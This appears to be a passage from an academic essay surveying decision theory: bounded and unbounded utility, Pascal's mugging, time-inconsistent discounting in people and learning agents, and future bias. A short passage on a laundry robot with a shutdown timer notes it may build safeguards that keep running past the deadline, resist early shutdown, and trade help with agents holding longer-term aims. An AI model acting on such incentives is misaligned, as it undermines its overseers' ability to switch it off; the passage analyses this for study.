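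Colyvan's method helps with unbounded utilities. If every prize in the St Petersburg gamble grows by one unit, the new gamble is plainly better, although both have infinite expected utility. Averaging the differences between their prizes gives the right answer, that the new gamble is better by one unit. *How to co-exist with nonexistent expectations* refines the method into a "conservative extension of expected utility theory". In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson (2026) argues that our evidence about the future may leave ordinary expected value theory unable to rank any option above another. He finds that several proposed extensions also fail to rank these options, but a strong enough one succeeds.

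Subtracting first can also seem to lead to circular preferences. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 0.1 units and has a 1% chance of paying 100, and all the tickets win or lose together. A bundle of 100 tickets then costs 10 units and has a 1% chance of paying 10,000. An agent with bounded utility might buy the tickets one by one but refuse to buy the bundle. After buying all 100, it would be willing to sell them as a bundle, and end up where it started or worse off.

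With $U(T) = T/(|T|+100)$ and a total of 0, an agent that compares the utilities of whole outcomes buys two tickets and stops. A third would lower its expected utility, because the agent counts what the first two would pay if they won. It ranks every number of tickets on a single scale, so its preferences can't form a cycle.

The worry is justified for an agent that subtracts *value* before applying $U$. This agent judges each trade by that trade's gains and losses alone, as if its total value so far were zero. It buys all 100 tickets for 10 units, then would sell them for as little as 2. At that price, it is certain to end up 8 units worse off. The agent is again restarting its utility, but now with each trade, so it ignores even the tickets it already holds.

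### Diminishing returns at a constant rate

Perhaps a good past could make everything matter less in the same proportion, as it does with the exponential utility $1 - e^{-T/80}$. An egoist with this utility would give up nothing to learn about their past.

But because this utility has no lower bound, the egoist would hand over 5 units to avoid a 1 in 340,000 chance of losing 800. If the mugger threatened to take 1600, the egoist would hand over the 5 units even if the chance were 1 in 7.5 billion. These figures are the same whatever the stock.

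A designer could restore the lower bound by using $e^{T/80} - 1$ for negative totals. The stock would then not affect any choice whose possible totals are all positive, which might cover almost everything a fortunate agent does. It would still affect how the agent responds to threats that could take the total below zero. This agent gives up the 5 units to avoid unlimited harm if the probability of that harm is above 6.1% when its total is 0, or above about 1 in 2.4 million when its total is 900. With $T/(|T|+100)$, the threshold at 900 was about 1 in 3800. The new curve flattens faster, so losing 5 units matters even less to an agent with a good past.

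### Counting only the future

An agent that counts only future value doesn't need to investigate its past, but its preferences can reverse as expected income arrives, and it still needs to know how good its future will be. The calculations above give the same results if the 900 or 1000 units are guaranteed future income, so a restarting agent with a secure future is as easy to mug as a whole-history agent with a good past. If the restarting agent doesn't know whether its other future income will be 0 or 1000 units, it would pay the same 0.54 units to find out.

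Leaving out the past is not enough for an altruist, because distant galaxies also have a present and a future. Beckstead and Thomas mention two narrower proposals, counting only value that one's actions could affect or counting only the difference one makes. They refer readers to existing objections to both, some dating back to C. D. Broad in 1914. They also point out that it can seem just as strange for a choice to depend on nearby goods that it leaves unchanged as on distant ones.

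### Accepting the dependence

Even if the past counts, it makes little difference when the stakes are small. If we divide the amounts in the familiar choice by 100, the agent can have 0.5 units for certain or an even chance of 1.8. With $U(T) = T/(T+100)$, this gamble is worth a sure 0.892 units at a stock of 0 and just under 0.9 at a very large stock, so the agent gambles in either case. Its stock could change the decision only if the sure amount were between those two values, and a mistake would then lose the agent less than 0.01 units. Over such a short range the utility curve is almost straight, so a larger stock shrinks all the differences in utility by nearly the same factor.

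The reply is much weaker for muggings and other long shots, the cases the bound was meant to handle. Its defenders can say that no sensible agent would believe the mugger. An agent that has lived a very long time without meeting anyone who could carry out such a threat has good evidence that nobody can.

This evidence may not be enough. Laplace's rule of succession, a crude way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, puts the probability of such an event next year at $1/(T+2)$ after $T$ years without one. For an agent with 900 years behind it, each worth one unit, this is 0.11%, about four times the probability at which it would give up the 5 units. As the agent ages, its estimate falls roughly as $1/T$, but the threshold falls as $1/T^2$. The agent therefore needs some other reason for disbelief, such as the laws of physics, or that anyone with such powers is unlikely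 to need 5 units.

A designer can make the past matter less by stretching the utility curve, replacing the 100 in it with 1,000,000. The agent then prefers the even chance of 180 to the certain 50 at every positive stock, so it has no reason to investigate its past before that choice. It also responds to a threat of unlimited harm in almost the same way at a total of 0 as at 900. But at either total it now pays if the probability of the harm is above about 1 in 200,000. With the original curve, it paid only if the probability was above 1 in 21 at a total of 0, or above 1 in 3800 at 900.

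## Weighting value by date, by delay and by age

An agent whose utility is a plain weighted sum of value can ignore its stock, but it may still abandon its plans if the weights change as time passes. Whether they change depends on whether the agent measures time from a fixed date or from the present, which keeps moving.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, illustrates the difference with a glass of champagne on 26 September. Someone may care about it because that day is near, in which case its weight will probably rise as the day approaches. Or they may care because it is their birthday, and then the champagne has the same weight in March as on the day before. In Strotz's formula, a person whose present date is $\tau$ values a consumption plan $C$ at

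$$\Phi_\tau = \int_0^T \lambda(t-\tau)\,u[C(t),t]\,dt$$

The weight $\lambda$ depends only on the delay from the present. The calendar date enters through $u$, the utility of consuming $C(t)$ at date $t$.

### Weights that depend on delay

Strotz considers a person who consumes a fixed supply of a good over a lifetime. Under the best plan, moving a little consumption from one date to another gains nothing, so the weight $\lambda(t-\tau)$ times marginal utility is the same at every date $t$. How the person divides consumption between two future dates $s$ and $t$ therefore depends on the ratio $\lambda(t-\tau)/\lambda(s-\tau)$. The person will later choose the same plan only if this ratio stays the same as $\tau$ advances. That requires $\lambda$ to change by a constant proportion per unit of time, so the weights must be geometric, $\lambda(n) = k^n$.

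The people in the first section who planned to wait for $110 and then took the $100 behave as if their weights were *hyperbolic*, for example $1/(1+n)$ for a delay of $n$ days. Thirty days ahead, the $100 is worth $100/31 \approx 3.23$ to them and the $110 a day later is worth $110/32 \approx 3.44$, so they plan to wait. They change their minds when the $100 is nine days away. On the day itself, the $100 is worth 100 to them and the $110 is worth only 55, so they would give up as much as $45 of the $100 to avoid waiting until tomorrow.

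The same weights make people put off unpleasant jobs. In an example from Callender, someone who has to clean the gutters dislikes doing it today twice as much as doing it tomorrow. When the job is a year away, a day's delay reduces the dislike by only 0.3%. So the person is almost indifferent between two consecutive days a year away, but strongly prefers the later one when the time comes.

Strotz's term for the naive agent described earlier, who doesn't foresee the change, is a spendthrift.

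### Weights that depend on the date

Weights tied to calendar dates cause no inconsistency, whatever their shape. Callender takes an example from the economist Eric Rasmusen, in which someone discounts at 5% a year from 2029 to 2039 and at 10% a year from 2040 to 2050. These weights are not geometric, but the person can calculate them all now and will still agree with them later.

A similar schedule based on delay would be 5% a year for the first ten years ahead and 10% a year after that. Suppose the person can have 100 units in 2045 or 107 in 2046. With Rasmusen's dates, the later amount is worth $107/1.10 \approx 97.3$ units in 2045, so the person prefers the 100 both in 2030 and in 2045. With rates that depend on delay, they also prefer the 100 in 2030, but by 2045 the extra year is discounted at 5%, so the 107 is worth 101.9 and they decide to wait. A specification that lists only the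 two rates therefore leaves open which amount the person chooses in 2045.

A designer can extend the calendar method by giving the agent a clock and letting its whole reward function depend on the time:

$$U(h) = \sum_t R_t(x_t)$$

An agent might get rewards for one task before noon and for another after noon. At noon the agent changes what it does, but not how it ranks complete histories, so this is whole-history utility. The agent would not gain by setting its clock back, provided $R_t$ depends on the actual time rather than the time its clock shows.

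One use of such a function is a shutdown timer. Suppose a laundry robot earns between 0 and 1 unit for each of 600 seconds and loses 600,000 units if it is still running afterwards. A plan that leaves it running with probability $q$ has an expected total of at most $600 - 600{,}000q$. If the robot has a sure way to shut down in time, it can guarantee at least 0, so under the best plan $q$ is at most 0.1%.

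The timer is less reliable if the robot can't be sure of the time or of whether it has shut down. The robot then has a reason to set up safeguards that keep working after the 600 seconds. The timer also gives the robot no reason to accept being switched off early, and the robot could still agree to help someone with longer-term aims in exchange for help with the laundry.

### Weights that change with age

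Strotz's formula multiplies a weight that depends only on delay by a utility that depends only on the date. Callender notes that this excludes interactions between delay and date, as when someone discounts the future less sharply in 2020 than in 2030.

Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, allow for this by giving the agent a separate list of weights, or *discount vector*, at each step of its life. At step $k$, it values a stream of rewards at

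$$V_k = \sum_{t \ge k} d^k_t\, r_t$$

where $d^k_t$ is the weight that the agent at step $k$ gives to a reward at step $t$. They prove that its plans are stable in every environment exactly when, for each $k$, there is a positive number $\alpha_k$ such that

$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \quad \text{for all } t \ge k$$

Each later vector must be proportional to the first over the steps that remain.

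One direction of the proof is short. If the vectors are proportional, moving from step 1 to step $k$ multiplies the value of every remaining plan by the same positive number, so the best plan stays the best.

For the other direction, suppose the vectors are not proportional. Then there are two future steps whose relative weights differ between the vectors. Say the agent at step 1 gives the later of the two half the weight of the earlier, while the agent at step $k$ gives it 0.7 of the weight. Now offer a choice between 0.6 units at the earlier step and 1 unit at the later one. At step 1 the agent compares 0.6 with 0.5 and plans to take the early reward. At step $k$ it compares 0.6 with 0.7 and waits. Whenever the relative weights differ, an early reward halfway between them will produce a reversal like this. (A separate argument covers steps to which one vector gives no weight.)

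Strotz's result is a special case. If the weights depend only on delay, the second vector is the first shifted by one step. The two can be proportional only if each weight is the previous one multiplied by the same constant.

Lattimore and Hutter apply the theorem to the common schemes:

| Scheme | Weight at step $k$ on a reward at step $t$ | Stable plans? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant horizon | 1 for the next $H$ steps, counting the present one, then 0 | No |
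| Fixed lifetime | 1 before step $m$, then 0 | Yes |
| Hyperbolic | $1/(1+\kappa(t-k))$ | No |
| Geometric | $\gamma^t$ | Yes |
| Power | $t^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$ | Yes |
| No discounting | 1 | Yes |

Under power discounting, an agent can become more patient with age and still keep to its plans, because the relative weight of any two dates never changes. With $\beta = 2$, an agent at step 10 gives a reward ten steps ahead a quarter of the weight of an immediate one. At step 100, it gives a reward with the same delay 83% of the weight of an immediate one.

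Another way to model ageing is to let the agent discount geometrically at every moment but change the discount factor over time. In *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023) give the example of such an agent choosing between 100 units at step 3 and 110 at step 4. At step 0 its factor is 0.95, so the options are worth 85.7 and 89.6, and it plans to wait for the 110. At step 1 its factor has dropped to 0.75, so the options are worth 56.3 and 46.4, and it now prefers the 100. A designer who wants patience to vary with age should therefore attach each discount factor to a particular step of life, instead of applying the current factor to the whole future.

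Small departures from the theorem's condition do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter show that the agent's loss, judged by its first vector, is at most roughly the sum of the differences between successive vectors. An agent using a geometric scheme therefore loses little from rounding errors or from cutting off the calculation far enough ahead. With $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards between 0 and 1 and a lookahead of 50 steps, the loss is at most about 0.05 out of a possible 9. But the bound is nearly tight, so large differences between vectors can cause losses almost as large as it allows.

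### An agent that waits for ever

The constant horizon causes the worst failure. Suppose an agent can stop at any step and collect a reward of ½ at step 1, ⅔ at step 2, ¾ at step 3 and so on. If it looks only at the present step and the next, it prefers ⅔ at step 2 to ½ now, so it waits. The same comparison makes it wait at every later step, so it never collects anything. A geometric agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ plans from the start to stop at step 3, and does so.

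Many game-playing programs look a fixed number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter say serious trouble of this kind seems rare in practice, presumably because few strategic games have rewards arranged this way.

An agent that knows how its weights will change can treat its later selves as other players in a game. Lattimore and Hutter look for a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, a policy under which no self, at any point, can do better by changing only its own action.

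In one of their examples, the agent at step 1 gives the next three rewards weights of 2, 1 and 2. It can take 4 units immediately, which it values at 8, or take 1 unit and continue. If it continues, its step-2 self will choose between 3 units immediately and 1 unit followed by 3. Counting the first unit, the step-1 self values these two continuations at 5 and 9, so it prefers the second. But the step-2 self gives the two remaining rewards weights of 3 and 1, so it values its options at 9 and 6 and will take the 3 units. The step-1 self can foresee this, so it compares 8 with 5 and takes the 4 units.

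If the tempting 3 units are changed to 1 and everything else stays the same, the step-2 self will choose 1 unit followed by 3, so the step-1 self continues. Both versions offer 4 units at once and the sequence 1, 1, 3, but the agent ends up with a different one in each. No agent with a single fixed discount vector would do this, because it would rank the two outcomes the same way in both versions. Lattimore and Hutter use a case like this to prove that equilibrium policies are not just ordinary discounting in another form.

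With foresight, the agent that waited for ever also stops. It has exactly two equilibrium policies, to stop at odd steps or to stop at even steps. Under the odd policy, waiting at step 1 would mean waiting until step 3, which is beyond the agent's horizon, so it stops and collects ½. Under the even policy, it can rely on its next self to stop, so it waits and collects ⅔. The first self would prefer the even policy, but Lattimore and Hutter know of no general rule for choosing between equilibria, which they see as another reason to use consistent weights.

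Finding an equilibrium can also be hard. Lattimore and Hutter prove that one always exists under their assumptions, but their proof gives no way to compute it. Gan and colleagues give a method for computing one in their own model under a further mild assumption. They also show that deciding whether some equilibrium begins with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time in every case. With a constant discount factor, finding an optimal policy takes polynomial time.

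### Weights on the past

Past value doesn't affect a choice between plain sums, so Lattimore and Hutter's condition covers only the remaining steps. Strotz includes the past in his integral but treats it as given.

Extending geometric weights backward has the odd result of giving past events more weight than present ones. If a year's delay reduces weight by 2%, an event fifty years ago has $0.98^{-50} \approx 2.7$ times the weight of one today. Callender notes that people tend to give past events less weight instead. He considers weights that decline in both directions from the present, but objects that they would be inconsistent over time because the peak moves with the present.

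This objection is right about rankings of complete histories, which change with age as they did for the thirty-year-old in the first section. But if utility is a plain sum, the change never gives the agent a reason to abandon its plan, because the weights on the remaining years stay in the same proportion to one another.

If the utility function is curved, reducing the weight on past value can make an agent reverse its plans, just as restarting utility can. Suppose an agent with $U(T) = T/(T+100)$ gives all future value full weight but lets past value fade by 10% a year. It has a stock of 20 units and will choose in five years between 50 units for certain and an even chance of 180, with nothing else happening before then. It prefers the gamble if its stock is above 12.5, so today it plans to gamble. In five years its stock will count for only $20 \times 0.9^5 \approx 11.8$, so it will take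 the 50.

Weights on the past can also matter to a plain sum if the views of future selves count. Ray and colleagues include them by taking a weighted average of the person's present view of her life and the views of her future selves.

Suppose a person consumes at ages 30, 50 and 70, and her self at each age halves the weight of consumption for every twenty years between it and her own age. The first three rows of this table show each self's view. The other rows combine the present self's view with those of later selves, whose views count either a tenth as much or equally.

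| Whose weights | Consumption at 30 | At 50 | At 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self at 30 alone | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Self at 50 alone | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Self at 70 alone | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| At 30, later selves count a tenth | 1.075 | 0.65 | 0.4 |
| At 50, later self counts a tenth | settled | 1.05 | 0.6 |
| At 30, later selves count equally | 1.75 | 2 | 1.75 |
| At 50, later self counts equally | settled | 1.5 | 1.5 |

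If the agent considered only her current self's view at each age, her plans would be stable, because consumption at 50 would always count twice as much as consumption at 70. If she also gives weight to her later selves' views, this ratio changes as she ages. When their views count a tenth as much as her current one, the ratio rises from 1.63 at age 30 to 1.75 at age 50. At 30 she would therefore rather have 1.7 units at 70 than 1 unit at 50, but at 50 she takes the 1 unit. When their views count equally, the ratio falls from 1.14 to 1, and at 50 she saves more than she had planned.

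The backward weights also affect how much she saves at thirty. If her later selves counted equally but gave no weight to their past, her weights at thirty would be 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and she would favour old age most. Because her later selves will give weight to their past, consumption in early life gains weight.

Ray and colleagues say that combining backward discounting with weight on future selves produces a sharp form of time inconsistency. In the published version, they apply the model to present bias, saving, anticipated regret and careers.

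Some experimental evidence supports backward discounting. Kvam, Baldwin and Westgate report that people discount past outcomes, as well as future ones, according to how far away they are. People often preferred a future outcome to a past one of the same size and distance, but this preference reversed when payoffs were low and when distances were large. A single discount rate for each direction may therefore be too simple.

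### Objectives with different discount rates

An agent may have several objectives and discount each at its own rate, like the agent in the first section that always planned to start work tomorrow. Each objective alone has geometric weights and leads to stable plans, but their sum does not.

Pitis shows that this problem is general. Suppose that each objective and their combination satisfy the axioms of expected utility and dynamic consistency, and that the combination is indifferent between two prospects whenever every objective is. A theorem of John Harsanyi's then implies that the combined value must be a weighted sum of the objectives' values. After one step, the future value of each objective $i$ is multiplied by its own factor $\gamma_i$, while the future value of the combination is multiplied by a single factor $\gamma_\Sigma$. If the weights are fixed, the combined value can remain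 a weighted sum and have a single factor only if all these factors are equal.

The solution is to let the weights depend on history. For each objective, the agent stores one number $y_i$, which starts at 1, and after each step it updates the number by

$$y_i \leftarrow y_i\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_\Sigma}$$

It then multiplies the objective's original weight by $y_i$. Pitis leaves open how to set $\gamma_\Sigma$, which affects comparisons between different starting states but not the relative weights of the objectives.

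In the procrastination case, the value of a day of play starts at 0.5 and halves with each day, while that of a day of work starts at 0.3 and falls by a tenth. After $n$ days, the agent should play only if

$$0.5 \times 0.5^n > 0.3 \times 0.9^n$$

This holds on the first day, when $n = 0$. On the second day, play is worth 0.25 and work 0.27, so the agent starts work as planned, and it never has a reason to stop.

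With constant discount factors, $y_i$ depends only on how many steps have passed, so the agent only needs to track time. If the discount factors depend on the agent's actions or state, as Pitis allows, it needs to remember more, but still only one number per objective. These numbers are weights, not totals of past value, and they serve a different purpose from the stock that an agent with a curved utility adds to its state.

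Consistency disadvantages the less patient person when the objectives belong to different people. Pitis mentions a household robot that serves a couple, Alice and Bob. If they start with equal weights, and Alice discounts by 5% per step and Bob by 10%, Alice's objective has about three times the weight of Bob's after 20 steps and more than 200 times after 100. Bob agreed to this at the start, in the sense that he then cared little about those later steps, but once they arrive he will care about them as much as Alice does.

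More generally, exact consistency lets the preferences of the first moment decide everything that follows. To soften this, Pitis proposes *historical discounting*, which moves the stored weights part of the way back towards current preferences at every step:

$$y_i \leftarrow \eta\, y_i\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_\Sigma} + (1-\eta)\,w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the objective's weight under current preferences, and $\eta$ is between 0 and 1. At $\eta = 1$ the agent is fully consistent, and at $\eta = 0$ it starts over at every step.

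Historical discounting gives up exact dynamic consistency, and how much this matters depends on $\eta$. If preferences don't change and $\gamma_\Sigma$ is 0.9, the agent in the procrastination case plays for one day if $\eta$ is above 0.9. At 0.8 it plays for two days before starting work, and at 0.6 or below it plays forever.

Pitis also tests the rule on an agent whose preferences change. Over the first ten steps, the agent gradually stops valuing ordinary play and comes to value a day of play every ten days.

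| $\eta$ | What the agent does | Value by its first day's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works for ever | 3.200 |

At 0.98, the agent loses almost nothing by its original standard and still ends up living by its new preferences, because its first-day preferences give so little weight to the distant future. If it had cared about the distant future nearly as much as the present, it would have lost more by departing from those preferences. Resetting the stored numbers every $N$ steps would be simpler, but it would make the original procrastinator take a day off every $N$ days.

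### Learning with hyperbolic weights

A designer can also keep the shape of hyperbolic discounting and avoid its reversals by counting delay from a fixed starting date. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) does this for agents that learn from rewards and may be averse to risk. It allows any positive weights $d_t$ that start at 1 and never increase.

Moghimi and colleagues extend the stock-based planner of Ávila Pires and colleagues by making the policy depend on time as well. After each step, the agent adds the new reward to its stock and divides the result by $d_{t+1}/d_t$, whereas the earlier planner always divided by the same $\gamma$. Because the agent knows the time, it can convert its stock back into starting units before applying its utility function. If the process has a known end, this removes the scaling condition that had ruled out combining bounded utilities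 with discounting. Moghimi and colleagues prove that exact backward induction then finds an optimal policy for any expected utility.

They illustrate the effect of the weights with a small grid in which an agent must commit to one of six targets. Some of the nearer targets are risky but have high average payoffs, and the farthest is almost safe. Combining three levels of risk aversion with two kinds of discounting, geometric with $\gamma = 0.8$ and hyperbolic with $d_t = 1/(1+t)$, gives six agents, and each chooses a different target. Switching from geometric to hyperbolic weights makes the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer target and both risk-averse agents choose a farther one. Hyperbolic weights fall quickly at first and slowly later, so once an agent has rejected the early gambles, it loses relatively little by waiting for a safer payoff.

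In a second test, an agent invested its savings and could buy one goal halfway through the period and another at the end. When the later goal was worth twice as much, the risk-neutral hyperbolic agent was much more likely than the geometric one to achieve the early goal. The difference was smaller for risk-averse agents, which tended to achieve a goal as soon as they could.

Moghimi and colleagues describe this as capturing preference reversals. But the agent keeps the weights it had at the start, so it doesn't change its mind during the investment period. Its willingness to wait does vary, depending on how far the two goals are from the start.

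For larger problems, they approximate the hyperbolic weights with a mixture of geometric ones. The weight $1/(1+t)$ is the average of $\gamma^t$ over all values of $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so an agent can learn a separate value for each of several discount factors and combine them. As time passes, a consistent agent has to shift the mixture towards the larger factors, because the powers of the smaller ones shrink faster. Pitis makes the same adjustment for separate objectives. One step of delay halves a reward's weight at the start, but reduces it by only an eleventh nine steps later. An earlier method by Fedus and colleagues (2019) uses the original mixture at every step, so its agent always discounts as if it had just started.

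Moghimi and colleagues compared the two versions on 50 Atari video games, with three training runs per game. The consistent version did better in 39 games. Its average improvement over the inconsistent version was 39.89%, with a median of 18.14%. They trained the agents for 40 million frames instead of the usual 200 million. They do not claim that either version matches the best existing systems.

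The consistent agent also has more information, since it knows how much time has passed. Moghimi and colleagues checked whether this explained the result by giving the time to an inconsistent agent as well, and the consistent agent still did considerably better. Another possible explanation is that the consistent agent becomes more patient during a game, while the inconsistent one stays as impatient as it was at the start. Some of the improvement may therefore come from looking further ahead, which a geometric agent with a high discount factor would also do.

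## Preferring that pain be past

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines waking up in hospital with no memory of the past few hours. He has come for an operation that is safe but very painful, and he can have no anaesthetic because he has to cooperate with the surgeon. Afterwards, a drug makes patients forget the operation. His nurse remembers the facts about two patients but not which of them he is. Either he had a ten-hour operation yesterday, or he will have a one-hour operation later today. While she checks, Parfit hopes that he is the patient who had the ten-hour operation, and he would be greatly relieved to learn that he was.

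Many people would hope for the same thing. Taken as a whole, the life with the longer operation has nine more hours of pain and no compensating benefit, so anyone who prefers it is ranking lives by what remains of them. The drug removes the memory of the pain, so the preference can't be a wish to avoid remembering it. The ledger in the first section has the same purpose.

*On Preferring that Overall, Things are Worse* (Greene, Latham and colleagues, 2021) calls future bias *absolute* if a person gives past pains and pleasures no weight. Such a person ranks lives as an agent with restarting utility does. Someone with a partial bias gives the past a reduced weight. Parfit's hope is consistent with either kind, since it requires only that an hour of past pain count less than a tenth as much as an hour of future pain.

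The philosopher Meghan Sullivan has claimed that people's bias toward the future is absolute. In *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, Dougherty (2015) finds that attitude odd. A person who had it wouldn't care whether their own childhood was full of friendship or bullying, although any decent person would care which kind a stranger had.

### How much people discount the past

In a 2008 experiment that Greene and colleagues describe, Eugene Caruso, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson asked people to set fair pay for a session of boring data entry. People awarded themselves 60% more if the work was still to come than if they had already done it. For a stranger, they recommended the same pay in both cases. If the pay reflects how bad the work seemed, past boredom counted about five-eighths as much as future boredom.

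Greene and colleagues tested a ratio of ten to one, as in Parfit's case. They recruited 522 people in the United States online and kept the 302 who answered the questions and passed an attention check. Some imagined being an astronaut who wakes up halfway through a ten-year voyage and briefly can't remember the ship's meal schedule. Either the astronaut's most disliked meal comes only once, tomorrow, or it has already come ten times, most recently yesterday. Other participants read versions about a favourite meal, or about an astronaut called Freddie instead of themselves.

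| Meal | People | Preferred the better future | Preferred the better voyage overall | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own disliked meal | 88 | 62.5% | 18.2% | 19.3% |
| Freddie's disliked meal | 70 | 77.1% | 12.9% | 10.0% |
| Own favourite meal | 70 | 12.9% | 65.7% | 21.4% |
| Freddie's favourite meal | 74 | 16.2% | 64.9% | 18.9% |

Most people preferred ten meals in the past to one in the future, whether the meals were good or bad. If the meals on a schedule are all equally good or equally bad, the majority gave a past bad meal less than a tenth of the weight of a future one, and a past good meal more than a tenth. Sullivan's claim therefore seems wrong about pleasures. It could still be right about pains, because nobody in this experiment compared one future pain with a hundred past ones. *Memory, Anticipation, and Future Bias* reports a later experiment by the same group, in which people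 preferred a future pleasure to a past one twice as great. The typical weight on past pleasures therefore seems to lie between a tenth and a half.

In 2020, Lee and colleagues found a much weaker bias. When the past and future amounts were equal, most adults and children in their study were future-biased. But when the past amount rose from one to two, most children and about half the adults switched to whatever gave less pain or more pleasure overall. Those adults must have given the past at least half the weight of the future, for pains as well as pleasures.

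Memory may explain part of the disagreement. Lee and colleagues had left open whether people would remember the past events, so in 2022 they tested whether memory affected the preference. Participants imagined an illness that wipes out a week of memories. Either they had received ten very painful injections during that week, or they would receive one the week after. If the memories were gone for good, adults tended to prefer the ten past injections. If the memories would soon return, adults were split, and most of those who preferred the single future injection said one injection was better than having to remember ten.

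These people wanted to avoid the future pain of remembering, so their answers are weak evidence of how much weight they gave to past pain itself. The version with permanent memory loss is the better test, and its result is close to Parfit's. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because most people still preferred the astronaut's ten bad meals to be in the past, even though the astronaut's memory of them would soon return.

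### Two pills and an extra minute of pain

*On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass* (Dougherty 2011) describes a patient who can act, whereas Parfit's can only hope. She enters hospital on Monday and is equally likely to be on either of two courses of surgery. The early course is a four-hour operation on Tuesday and a one-hour operation on Thursday. The late course is a single three-hour operation on Thursday. All the operations are painful, and each leaves her with amnesia for several days. She can always see the date on a calendar.

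On Monday, she can take a pill called Help Early. It shortens Thursday's pain by 29 minutes if she is on the early course and lengthens it by 31 minutes if she is on the late course. On Wednesday, she can take a pill called Help Late, which lengthens Thursday's pain by 30 minutes if she is on the early course and shortens it by 30 minutes if she is on the late course. She knows from the start that she will be offered both pills.

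| Pain the patient counts | Early course | Late course | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, no pills | 5 h | 3 h | 2 h | 4 h |
| Monday, with Help Early | 4 h 31 min | 3 h 31 min | 1 h | 4 h 1 min |
| Wednesday, after Help Early | 31 min | 3 h 31 min | 3 h | 2 h 1 min |
| Wednesday, after both pills | 1 h 1 min | 3 h 1 min | 2 h | 2 h 1 min |

On Monday, all the pain is still to come, so the early course is the worse outcome. Help Early adds a minute to the average but halves the gap between the two outcomes, so she takes it. By Wednesday, Tuesday's operation is past if it happened at all, and she no longer counts it. The late course is now the worse outcome. Help Late narrows the gap without changing the average, so she takes that too. She will suffer for a total of 5 hours and 1 minute on the early course or 3 hours and 1 minute on the late one, which is a minute more in either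 case than if she had taken neither pill.

She takes the pills because she is averse to risk. Dougherty assumes that in an even gamble, she will accept some increase in average pain for any narrowing of the gap between the two outcomes. One minute is only an example, and he would use a smaller increase for a patient who wouldn't accept a minute.

A future-biased patient who cares only about average pain would refuse Help Early, which adds a minute, and would have no reason to take Help Late. A risk-averse patient who counts past pain in full would take Help Early but refuse Help Late, because on Wednesday she would still see the early course as worse, and it would widen the gap between the courses from one hour to two. The pump therefore works only on a patient who is both future-biased and risk-averse.

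Planning ahead doesn't protect the patient. Suppose the badness of a prospect is the square of the hours of pain still to come. On Monday, Help Early reduces expected badness from 17 to 16.4 if she will later refuse Help Late, and from 18.25 to 17.1 if she will take it. On Wednesday, Help Late is better for her whether or not she took Help Early. Expecting to take Help Late even makes her easier to exploit, because she will then accept up to about 9 extra minutes of pain on average in exchange for Help Early, compared with less than 6 if she expects to refuse Help Late.

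Dougherty notes that the agent's Monday and Wednesday selves are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Hedden compares an agent's earlier and later selves to the players in such a dilemma.

This pump works even on an agent with exponential utility, which can safely ignore a known past and so escapes the restarting agent's money pump. Suppose the patient's badness is $e^x$ for $x$ hours of pain still to come. Help Early then reduces expected badness from 84 to 63 on Monday, and Help Late reduces it from 17.7 to 11.6 on Wednesday, so she takes both. Exponential utility doesn't protect her because she doesn't know how much pain she has already had, and that amount is linked to how much is still to come. Four hours of past pain should multiply her badness by $e^4$ if she is on the early course, but the factor is 1 if she is on the late course, so ignoring the past gives the two courses the wrong relative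 weights.

Two families of utility function make it safe to ignore a known past. Only the linear family also makes it safe for this patient, because past pain can't affect the value of a pill when utility is linear.

### Which attitude to blame

Dougherty sees four possible responses. We could accept that a rational person can fall victim to a pain pump, or we could reject risk aversion, future bias or only the combination of the two. He hesitantly rejects future bias. Someone who is liberal when young and conservative in middle age no longer endorses their earlier views, so the change doesn't seem irrational. But he thinks a future-biased person endorses both of their conflicting rankings, and so ought to act like a single agent over time.

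The meaning of "endorses" is unclear here, a problem that Podgorski's survey of the debate, *Rationality and Time Bias* (2025), also raises for arguments of this kind. Endorsing the preferences can't just mean believing that they are rational, because someone could have good evidence for a false belief about rationality. Nor can it mean wanting to have them, because on Monday Dougherty's patient would prefer her Wednesday self to refuse Help Late, and so has a reason to want that self not to be future-biased.

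In *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?*, Braddon-Mitchell, Latham and Miller (2023) agree that combining future bias with risk aversion is irrational, but deny that this makes either one irrational. Circular preferences are also irrational together, though each is fine by itself. Braddon-Mitchell and his colleagues argue that to blame either future bias or risk aversion, Dougherty needs a principle they call *additivity*, which holds that two permissible preferences are also permissible together unless we have a clear intuitive grasp of why they clash. We are supposed to have such a grasp for circular preferences but not for future bias and risk aversion.

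They reply that the pain pump is about as easy to understand as the ordinary money pump. If understanding a pump gives us the required grasp, we have it in both cases, and additivity doesn't apply to the patient. If understanding a pump doesn't give us that grasp, we lack it in both cases, and circular preferences are a counterexample to additivity.

Circular preferences differ from those of Dougherty's patient in a way this reply leaves out. Most people can tell that something is wrong with circular preferences before they see a money pump, because someone who has them will prefer another option to whichever one they choose from the full menu. Dougherty's patient has an orderly ranking on each day. But this difference gives no positive reason to accept additivity, and a future-biased person who is indifferent to risk loses nothing to the two pills. Braddon-Mitchell and colleagues seem right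 on this point.

Preston Greene and Sullivan also question risk aversion about pain. People often justify insurance by pointing out that each further loss of money hurts more than the last. Greene and Sullivan note that this reasoning doesn't carry over to Dougherty's patient if every minute of pain is equally bad. That is a fair objection to Dougherty's treatment of ordinary patients, but it doesn't help an agent whose utility is a curved function of total value. The curve makes the agent averse to some risks even if every minute feels the same.

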